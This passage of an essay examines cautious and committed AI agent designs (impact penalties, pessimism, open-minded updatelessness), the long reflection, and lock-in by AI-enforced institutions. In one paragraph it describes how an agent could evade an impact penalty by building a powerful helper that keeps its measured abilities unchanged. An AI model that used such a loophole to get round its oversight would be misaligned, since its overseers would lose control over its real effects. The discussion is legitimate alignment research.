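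This is a remarkable guarantee for an agent facing irreversible choices, but it applies to an agent that nobody could run, because the calculations are intractable. The guarantee also makes no distinction between good and bad novelties. A setting that stops the agent from felling the first ancient grove could also stop it from being the first to cure a disease. And after the mentor has felled one grove, felling another may no longer count as unprecedented.

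The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true world from the beginning. The "unknown unknowns" are therefore unknown only to the designers, since the agent already models them but considers them unlikely. Grant and Quiggin's precautionary rule, by contrast, is for agents whose models omit the danger. Armstrong raises a different objection, that $\beta$ doesn't specify when an agent should be conservative. The pessimistic agent hesitates whenever its leading models predict different rewards, whether they differ over a new physics or tomorrow's weather. It may also proceed without hesitation through a change of ontology if all the leading models predict a high reward.

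### Whether "impact" depends on the current ontology

Turner thinks an event's impact depends on how it changes what people and other agents can achieve, so designers who want to limit an agent's impact shouldn't measure how much the world has changed. A gust of wind moves many air molecules but hardly matters to anyone, while a stolen key can ruin someone's day. Impact defined this way depends less on how the world is described. For example, a robot bolted to the floor is stuck whether its model contains cells, floorboards or atoms.

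The method would have helped the corridor robot before it knew about the fifth cell. Suppose it has four auxiliary goals, one for standing in each of the cells it believes exist, and that the small loss from walking can be ignored. The robot can reach all four goals if it can move, but only one if it is bolted to a cell. Bolting therefore changes its abilities by three-quarters, and with $\lambda=0.67$ the penalty is about 0.5. The robot would stay mobile unless bolting itself down were worth more than that under its present goal. None of the auxiliary goals involves a longer corridor, but the robot must be able to move to reach them all.

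The melted coin is a harder case. An agent's model might describe a coin only by its metal and shape. If the agent melts down a rare coin and casts a perfect replica, the state in its model is the same before and after. $Q_i$ is then the same for every auxiliary goal expressible in the model's terms, so the finished replica carries no penalty. Adding more random goals doesn't help, since all of them are functions of the same states. If the owner later comes to care about the coin's history, the agent will have destroyed something its model couldn't represent.

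So attainable utility preservation can protect values nobody has named if those values depend on distinctions the agent already draws. If they depend on new distinctions, it protects them only incidentally, though it may well do so. A planner who knew nothing about rare species would still find that a dam interferes with fishing, rafting and grazing, and penalizing those losses would protect some of the species too. Such protection depends on the overlap between goals seen in the grid worlds extending to goals in a richer ontology, which nobody can test until the agent has that ontology.

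Pessimism has a similar limit. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need a fixed list of states, because its models can take account of everything it has observed. But it can only be cautious about events that affect those observations. If its sensors can't distinguish the original coin from the replica, no value of $\beta$ will make it hesitate.

Armstrong has used his own idea to criticize Turner's. In familiar situations, an agent that keeps its abilities roughly constant also has little power and few side effects, but this connection can fail in unfamiliar ones. For example, the agent could build a powerful helper to pursue its goal and tell it to keep the agent's own abilities just as they would have been otherwise. The measured penalty would be low despite an enormous effect on the world, so "impact" would have splintered in the same way as "red cube".

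He also doubts that an agent can avoid side effects without some idea of what things mean to people. If one conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a diner and another is carrying a vase that will fall off the end, people want the agent to leave the sushi alone and rescue the vase, though both objects are about to be destroyed. An agent can't work out from random auxiliary goals which loss people would mind. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to using the method as a complete guide to behaviour than to using it as a restraint.

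### Why an agent might bind itself early

All these designs make the agent hold back, which other agents can exploit. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel will win if the other driver can still steer. Agents that can predict each other therefore have some reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought very carefully.

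An agent can commit by being "updateless", which means choosing a complete plan from its initial viewpoint and keeping to it, even after seeing evidence that makes the plan look bad. Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what such an agent should do if it later thinks of something it hadn't considered. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against someone who predicts her plan perfectly and moves first. If she plans to drive straight no matter what, a normal opponent foresees this and swerves. But some opponents might be "crazy" and never swerve.

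| Alice's plan | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight on | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the opponent doesn't | −1 | −1 |

If $p$ is the probability of a crazy opponent, the unyielding plan is worth $-10p$ and the flexible one $-1$, so Alice should be unyielding if $p$ is below 1 in 10. But suppose she has never considered that an opponent might be crazy, so she commits to driving straight. Then she sees the other car coming at her and considers the possibility for the first time.

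A "closed-minded" Alice ignores the thought and keeps to her plan. She can't always do this, since she might discover a rule that forbids what she planned to do. An "open-minded" Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, had she been aware of them, and then follows the plan she should have committed to. If that probability is 50 per cent, she swerves.

Open-mindedness in this sense is still quite different from ordinary learning. If the answer is 5 per cent, the unyielding plan was worth −0.5 and the flexible one −1, so she drives straight on, even though the other car hasn't swerved by now and probably won't. LessWrong's definition page, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

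Opponents can exploit this. Suppose a normal opponent knows that Alice will think of crazy drivers if he fails to swerve, and will then give them a probability of 50 per cent. He drives straight at her, she swerves, and he wins a game that he would have lost against a closed-minded Alice. She can protect herself by refusing to revise her plan whenever that would let somebody exploit her. But by her new estimate she meets a crazy driver half the time, so refusing lowers the value of her plan from −1 to −5. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both follow the plan it should have chosen and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would accept the exploitation, which seems the better choice here, though an agent whose rivals decide what it hears about may fare worse than Alice.

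An agent that thinks of a new possibility needs a rule for assigning new probabilities. A popular proposal is that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If rain was twice as likely as snow before anyone thought of hail, it should still be twice as likely afterwards. Critics reply that becoming aware of a new possibility can itself be relevant to how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of rule open, and Alice's decision depends entirely on it.

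An agent using open-minded updatelessness revises only the probabilities of outcomes and takes their values as given, but an ontological crisis puts those values in doubt. The approach works when the new possibility is that the other driver is crazy, since Alice already knows how bad a crash is. If the new possibility is that the other car contains a thousand copies of its driver, she may not know what value to give a crash. Macé and colleagues list, but don't answer, the question of whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values.

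### A promise to one's wisest earlier self

Clifton has suggested a broader version called "really open-minded updatelessness". The agent would accept new hypotheses, better ways of setting probabilities, and any other refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. Such refinements could include new concepts, values and theories of rational choice.

It is hard to define "wise." Suppose an agent promises to do whatever the wisest version of its earlier self would have wanted. It defines that version as one that reasons perfectly from its present hypotheses, ontology and principles for assigning probabilities, which seems undemanding at the time. Years later, it comes to agree with DiGiovanni that some questions don't deserve a precise probability, or gives up probabilities altogether. The promise still requires it to work out what a perfect Bayesian would have done and to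 act on that, though nobody intended to bind it to a theory it had dropped.

The obvious remedy is to leave "wise" undefined and let the later self interpret it, but the more a commitment leaves to later judgement, the less effective it is. A commitment wins a game of Chicken only if the other driver can predict what it requires. If Alice has promised to do whatever turns out to be wise, he can't tell whether she will swerve, and he may doubt that she has promised anything.

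Nor does anyone have a satisfactory definition in between. It would have to distinguish improvements in judgement from manipulation and aimless drift. An improvement could be defined as whatever the agent would accept with full information, but no finite agent can have full information, and it is unclear which parts matter most. The definition could also fail in circumstances its designers never thought of, which is the problem it is supposed to solve. An agent could start with a rough definition, but to know whether it was good enough, the agent would need some of the wisdom it is trying to define. Leaving the question to successors doesn't avoid this problem, because they will begin with whatever attitudes their makers gave them.

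### What each design has to hold fixed

No agent can revise everything at once. Each of these designs works by keeping some concepts still while others change:

| Design | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Caution when the goal splinters | The training examples, and a standard for which readings are natural | The features in the model, and the goal stated in terms of them |
| Attainable utility preservation | The list of possible states, and what counts as doing nothing | The designers' goal, if it depends on those states |
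| Pessimism | The reward signal, the set of models, and trust in the mentor | Which models the agent believes |
| Open-minded updatelessness | The values of outcomes, and the starting point for judging plans | Hypotheses and their probabilities |
| The broader version | A definition of wisdom | Everything else |

Armstrong's design comes closest to addressing an ontological crisis directly, since it is the only cautious design that lets the agent's features change and checks what happens to the goal. It is also the least developed, whereas Cohen and Hutter have theorems and Turner has experiments because their designs keep fixed the things that an ontological crisis would change.

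The cautious designs mostly depend on concepts close to the agent's everyday work, such as which states differ, which action is a safe default and what its sensors record. People can often notice when one of these is wrong. An owner who sees the agent treat a replica as the original coin can tell it to start recording where coins came from. She may already have lost one coin because of the mistake, but the agent will treat the others differently. The full penalty also gives the agent less reason to resist the correction.

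The commitment designs depend on a concept of good judgement, and no experiment would show that the agent had picked the wrong one. A wrong choice is also harder to correct later, because a promise that its maker can easily rewrite has little effect on others. An agent therefore has little reason to take that risk unless it has rivals. It may then have to, since a driver known to swerve whenever she is unsure will lose many games of Chicken.

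Such an agent can at least choose what to make promises about. A binding agreement to split the copper in a mine is fairly safe, because independent tests for copper give the same results, and a new physics is unlikely to have much effect on that. An agreement to share the galaxy equally among "persons" is far riskier, because the parties may later find that they never agreed on how to count copies of a person.

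## The long reflection: postponing permanent choices until more is understood

Several philosophers have proposed that humanity postpone all its largest choices until it understands them better, and they call this period of waiting the long reflection. A civilization that doesn't know how to count persons, for example, could put off dividing the galaxy among them until it does.

Toby Ord describes the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently destroying its potential is low and stays low. It then reflects on what it wants, and finally sets about achieving it. Ord wants people to be fairly confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold step that could fix much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology. He doesn't ask them to finish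 moral philosophy before the third phase begins.

William MacAskill gives a similar account in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He imagines a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and different cultures try out different answers. Migration would be fairly free, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before spreading to other stars. Ord also suggests centuries or more, Wei Dai suggests thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill has elsewhere pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

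### What the waiting is for

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argued for keeping options open because people may currently be confused about what is valuable, and may not even be able to imagine the best futures. If so, he wrote, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognize value and steer towards it.

This is quasi-option value for a whole civilization, but Bostrom wants to protect the ability to choose well rather than a particular list of options. This helps if a new ontology might change the list. An owner who still has her judgement, her records and an unmelted coin can decide to care about the coin's history, even if nobody had listed history as something to preserve.

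Bostrom used the argument to support preventing extinction and other permanent catastrophes. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that long, careful reflection is only one possible result of humanity's survival, and perhaps not the most likely. Suppose a society that reflects would choose a future worth 50, and one that drifts would end up with a future worth −20. If only one surviving society in five reflects, survival has an expected value of −6. Someone less worried about future suffering might value the drifting future at zero, which would raise the expected value of survival to 10, still far below 50. Bostrom did ask for a future humanity inclined to use its powers wisely, but preventing extinction doesn't by itself produce that inclination.

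Except for Dai, none of these writers relies mainly on changes of ontology. Bostrom comes closest, since people who are confused about value, or can't imagine the best outcomes, may well be using concepts that will break down. Ord is mostly concerned with ordinary uncertainty about what people would want after thinking about it. MacAskill is more worried about error. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he points out that many past utopias now look dystopian. Their designers knew what they wanted, but later generations thought they were wrong to want it. Dai also fears that people won't know how to value the strange things they find.

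A civilization undecided between two known moral theories could give half of the reachable galaxies to each, so at least half would go to the right one. It can't set aside a share for a theory nobody has thought of, except by leaving that share unused. Ontological change is therefore a better reason than ordinary moral uncertainty to keep resources in reserve, provided people can expect to learn how to use them.

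### How a choice could become permanent

Attempts to lock in the future have a poor record. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion gradually returned after his death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) explains why such failures are weak evidence that similar attempts would fail in a world with artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

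An institution with a very long-term goal would first have to preserve the goal. Writing preserves a sentence, but later readers may disagree about how it applies to a new case. Digital storage could preserve an entire mind, which the institution could consult about new cases. Errors in storage are easy to control. Suppose each of three copies of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and every year the institution corrects any copy that differs from the other two. It would then lose that bit about once in 300 billion years, and more copies would make the loss even rarer.

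The institution would also have to keep acting on the goal. At present it must employ people, who have aims of their own, but AI systems could do the work if somebody learned how to give them the intended goal. These systems might still drift from it as they learned new things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for each hard decision, or asking many copies with different experiences to vote. If each of 11 copies has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that a majority have drifted is about 3 in 10,000.

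Voting doesn't help if a discovery confuses every copy in the same way, as a new ontology might. A fresh copy of the coin robot would understand the new physics no better than the old one did. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a drastic alternative, in which a sufficiently conservative institution halts work in philosophy, or even all technological and social progress, so that nobody ever encounters a situation where the original values give an unclear answer. The institution would avoid an ontological crisis by limiting what everybody else could find out, much as the diamond-maximizer's designer avoided one by making it able to conceive only of classical atoms.

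Finally, the institution would need protection from outsiders. If it dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could store copies of everything it needed in many places and watch for rivals. It could also stop anyone from settling space without permission. Alien civilizations might still overthrow it, and it would eventually run out of usable energy.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and protection solid but are less sure about keeping AI systems faithful. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether anyone would choose such stability.

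Ord considers a feature of the future locked in when it is almost impossible to change, whereas Finnveden and colleagues consider it locked in when an extremely well-informed observer could predict that it would last. By their definition, a successful long reflection would also end in lock-in, because a society that had thought everything through would be unlikely to change its mind. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish such a society from a dictator who locked in the first idea that came to him.

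Later work at Forethought considers less extreme ways the present could shape the distant future. MacAskill's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, lasting self-modification, the settlement of space, concentrated power and AI-enforced institutions. Several of these could happen without anyone intending to settle humanity's values. For instance, people might want immortality simply because they don't want to die, but it would also remove one of the main ways old opinions disappear.

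In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and the odds are now even. The variance would fall by a third if the odds moved to about 79 to 21, in either direction, by the end of the century. MacAskill is not confident in his estimate, but if it is right, a great deal would be settled before a long reflection had properly begun, though most of the variance would remain.

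### What a century of delay costs

More galaxies pass permanently out of reach with every year of delay, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Neither light nor a spacecraft leaving Earth today will ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls this limit the event horizon and notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it.

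This seems to call for haste. But Ord points out that the loss is slow relative to what remains, at about one part in five billion a year. Over a century it comes to

$$\frac{100}{5{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{50{,}000{,}000}.$$

A century of reflection therefore makes up for the lost galaxies if it raises the expected value of the rest by more than one part in 50 million. A one-in-a-million chance of making the future just over 2 per cent better would be enough. The civilization that had to choose between copies of one happy mind and many different minds could wait only about eleven years if it lost 1 per cent a year by delaying. If it lost one part in five billion a year, it could wait nearly 600 million years.

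Waiting loses galaxies, but the greater danger is probably that something destroys the civilization while it is still thinking. The table assumes that Ord's rate stays constant and that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million a year, which would be very low by present standards.

| Length of reflection | Reachable galaxies lost | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 0.01% |
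| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 63% |

Some of this risk would exist whether or not people waited, so only the part that settling space would have removed counts against waiting. That part may be large, because a civilization spread over many galaxies could survive disasters that would destroy one confined to Earth. *What is existential security* notes that even a very low risk will practically guarantee a catastrophe if it stays the same for long enough. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a million years, a civilization would need a yearly risk of about one in 100 million.

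People alive at the start of the long reflection may also lose out, because if the postponed choices included changes to human biology, they might include a treatment for ageing. Someone who cares especially about present people will therefore consider a century's delay a much greater loss than Ord's figure implies.

### Getting everyone to wait

A civilization gains little by waiting if one of its members goes ahead anyway. Suppose 100 groups could each launch ships to other galaxies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one of them launches within 10,000 years is about 63 per cent. If the ships travel at nearly the speed of light, later ships can't overtake them. Finnveden and colleagues give independent waves of settlement as an example of lock-in, because the settlers might never again be able to coordinate.

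Fear of being second could also make patient groups hurry. For example, two groups might both prefer to reflect before settling space. Either can settle now and get a result worth 50. If it waits, it gets 90 if the other group also waits, but only 10 if the other goes ahead. Each group should therefore wait only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to wait. Both could abandon reflection, even though they agree on its value, because neither trusts the other to wait.

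This problem is easier than one in which each group would gain by cheating, because a group that can see its rival waiting has every reason to wait too. Inspections would help, and so would an agreement not to claim territory. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends pressing for an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that nations with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. That might solve the trust problem completely, but the enforcers could be very hard to remove after the reflection ended.

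### A pause that nobody can end

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this danger is reason enough to reject the whole proposal. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he observes that irreversible change is common and mostly comes from many people making similar small choices, not from grand decisions. Within a few decades, the results are so widespread that undoing them would cost an enormous amount. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would need far more power over everyday life than it would need to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic.

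After several generations under such a government, Hanson argues, people would be used to a static world of discussion, and many would think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. If twenty blocs all have to agree, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of ending the reflection at any one vote is about 12 per cent. A simple majority could end it much more easily, but could also end it too early.

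MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a related process called "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenched power can become a longer one. Suppose a world government can initially secure itself for twenty years. If it adds fifteen years of security during each decade in office, it will have twenty-five years left after the first decade and thirty after the second. If it adds only five, its time will run out after four decades. A government set up to guard a temporary pause could pass the threshold of ten years gained per decade without planning to.

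*Beyond Existential Risk* provides a way to weigh such a government's benefits against its costs. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if people do avoid one. Compared with a baseline $b$, an action $x$ changes the expected value of the future by

$$(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

The first term is the benefit of greater safety, and the second is the change in how good a surviving future would be. In the essay's example, terrorists with biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A strong world government would remove that risk but permanently make the future 5 per cent worse, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If an undamaged future is worth 100, safety adds 1 and the loss of quality subtracts 5, so the world government lowers the expected value by 4.

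The same sort of calculation applies to a regime that guards the long reflection. Suppose the future would be worth 100 without the regime, 120 if the regime ended on time, and 50 if it never ended. The regime is then worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below about 29 per cent. Hanson thinks there is a very real possibility that such a regime would continue forever, but he doesn't estimate the probability.

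Ord himself warns that a world government could permanently lock in bad values, and guesses that the bare minimum of binding international constraints would give better security. His proposal is also narrower than the one Hanson attacks. It concerns bold actions that could lock in substantial parts of humanity's future, which excludes most of the small changes Hanson describes. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important actions. Postponing a short list of choices, such as settling other galaxies and adopting constitutions that nobody can amend, seems defensible on both views.

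Even a short list needs enforcement, and whoever writes it has to decide what happens when it expires. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments approve them again, which protects people from a ban that lasts forever through inertia. But if a ban on space settlement lapsed because of an unrelated quarrel, ships could leave before anyone renewed it, while keeping the ban a decade too long would lose only about one part in 500 million of the reachable galaxies. For space settlement, a ban that continues until a clear majority lifts it looks safer, as long as we can count on the majority still having a vote.

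It is also doubtful that the first two phases can be kept apart. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the proposal, reports the objection that people can't make themselves safe without making some of the decisions they meant to postpone. For instance, a treaty strong enough to control dangerous weapons may determine who holds power for a long time afterwards. People then have to trade off reducing risk against keeping options open in each case.

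### Would people think well while they waited?

*The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that a pause could make people worse at thinking. War and commerce favor groups that understand the world. If a society removed these pressures, ideas could spread because they were pleasant to believe or won their supporters a larger share of resources. Without economic growth, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would often use moral arguments to win disputes over who deserved what. The essay notes that Japan, after largely shutting out the world in the seventeenth century, made no great intellectual advance during its isolation.

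The essay assumes a fairly harsh restriction on growth, and admits that MacAskill may not intend one. Competition is also an unreliable guide to moral truth, since a society can become rich and powerful by treating people terribly. But the objection is much stronger if the reason for waiting is that concepts may fail. Nobody could have discovered quantum fields by debating the good life. A society that banned large experiments because they used too many resources might reflect for 10,000 years within its original ontology and become more confident in it.

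In one description of the long reflection, MacAskill assumed that people would begin it with an amazing empirical understanding of the world. They might, but physicists have wrongly thought their subject nearly complete before. A pause meant to catch an ontological crisis has to allow the research that could cause one. The essay proposes reflecting while the economy grows and people settle other galaxies, which lets the research continue but no longer postpones settlement, the most permanent of the choices. People could instead ban only settlement, at least until researchers needed more resources than one solar system could supply.

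MacAskill's more recent concept of viatopia partly avoids the objection. A viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is only one proposal for what it might look like. He compares viatopia to higher ground, which travellers lost in the wilderness know they should reach even though they don't know where they should end up. To identify it, he suggests looking for things that would help a society whatever its aims. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants to preserve options and improve the way people deliberate.

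This resembles the design of an agent that preserves its ability to reach many random goals, and it shares that agent's strengths. Wealth and knowledge would probably be useful under most values that people haven't thought of yet, just as a clean floor was useful for most goals in a small grid world. It also has the same weakness, because people can only test whether something is useful "whatever they are aiming for" against aims they can describe. MacAskill also wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which raises a milder form of Hanson's worry.

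### No neutral place to start from

A reader of the stagnation essay argued that many people devote themselves to a moral cause because the state of the world seems desperate. In a long reflection, most emergencies would already be resolved, so people might never form such commitments. The reader didn't think this was good or bad in itself. But it shows that the conditions under which people reflect can affect their conclusions, and that somebody has to choose those conditions.

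In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He had found this view attractive, but he identifies problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. The circularity arises because we have to choose which version of a person is ideal. One person might want to be guided by a calm, detached version of herself, and another by a version that had witnessed great suffering. Each choice already expresses some of the values that the idealization was supposed to supply.

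The result of a long reflection can depend on the order in which people consider questions. Suppose a society has to decide which animals have rights. It places humans at 0 on a scale, chimpanzees at 1, dogs at 2 and fish at 3, and gives rights to any animal no more than 1 away from something that already has them. If it considers chimpanzees first, then dogs, then fish, all of them get rights. If it applies the same rule to the same facts in the opposite order, it rejects the fish, which are 3 away from humans, and then the dogs, which are 2 away, and gives rights only to the chimpanzees.

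The society can remove this effect by reopening its old decisions. Once chimpanzees have rights, dogs are close enough to qualify, and then fish are too. So reversible decisions have an advantage here even without new facts. But reopening them doesn't show that the rule was right. Some people would say that the society had gradually overcome a prejudice, and others that small steps had led it astray. A procedure for settling that dispute would also need to be justified.

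Chimpanzees get rights in either order, so the society can protect them before it finishes reflecting. There is less to gain by waiting when many reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer, but if they lead to different answers, waiting may only reveal the one produced by whichever procedure people happened to choose.

Carlsmith keeps a more modest role for reflection. People who already value something can make mistakes in pursuing it, and they can decide how much authority to give the conclusions of various processes and imagined advisers. But they can't forever try to approximate who they would become in ideal conditions, and at some point, often here and now, they have to create themselves. If he is right, a civilization should keep waiting as long as it is learning things it would want to know before choosing, but it shouldn't expect reflection to remove the need to choose.

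### Passing a mistake on to successors

A civilization could leave the reflection to successors that think better than it does. This is sensible for many questions, since a better physicist can check a worse one's calculations. *Clarifying ‘wisdom’* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that deferring to successors is much less reliable for what it calls wisdom concepts, defined as those that help determine what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake and on which nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another. They include standards for rational belief, theories of how to make decisions, and views about what is fundamentally real.

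In his illustration, two copies of an AI have become as capable as possible in every field where someone can test the answers, and have made the world safe. They discuss whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. One copy puts the probability that distant superintelligences make decisions as it does at 0.213. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this number. The first answers that the principles work, but they are also the standards by which it judges whether something works. The copies then look up their developers' views, intending to use an idealized version of them, but discover that they don't know what "idealized" means.

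Greater intelligence may not help AI systems find a mistake in the standard they use to check their work. If each generation finds and fixes nine-tenths of the testable mistakes it inherited, only one in a thousand is left after three generations. But if the first generation was wrong about what counts as a mistake, its successors may check their work by the same standard and find nothing wrong. Grant and Quiggin's decision-maker was in a similar position, because by her own model the study that would have saved her was a waste of money.

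Ontology is one area where this could happen. An AI might start out believing that mathematical structures are the most basic things that exist, or that physical objects are. DiGiovanni points out that such a view can affect how an agent deals with infinite worlds. Physics might narrow the choice but probably wouldn't settle it, so a successor could inherit its maker's answer and never observe anything that counted against it.

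DiGiovanni argues that an AI that does what its makers intend may still lack the right attitudes, and that people can't infer those attitudes from its behaviour. An AI may be very capable in testable fields and have no wish to take power from humans, yet approach untestable questions in a way its makers would reject if they thought about it. Copying human minds and deferring to them doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody would have to decide which humans to copy, and competition might favour some philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merits.

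DiGiovanni concludes that people need to think about some of these concepts in advance, at least at a high level, but he leaves open how much to do and on which concepts. His argument also applies to the people doing this work, who can't verify their own starting attitudes any better than a successor could. They can at least avoid giving every successor the same starting attitudes, since systems that all descend from a single ancestor may agree because they share its mistake. If some systems begin with precise probabilities and others without them, a disagreement between them will show where a conclusion depends on that choice, though not which side is right.
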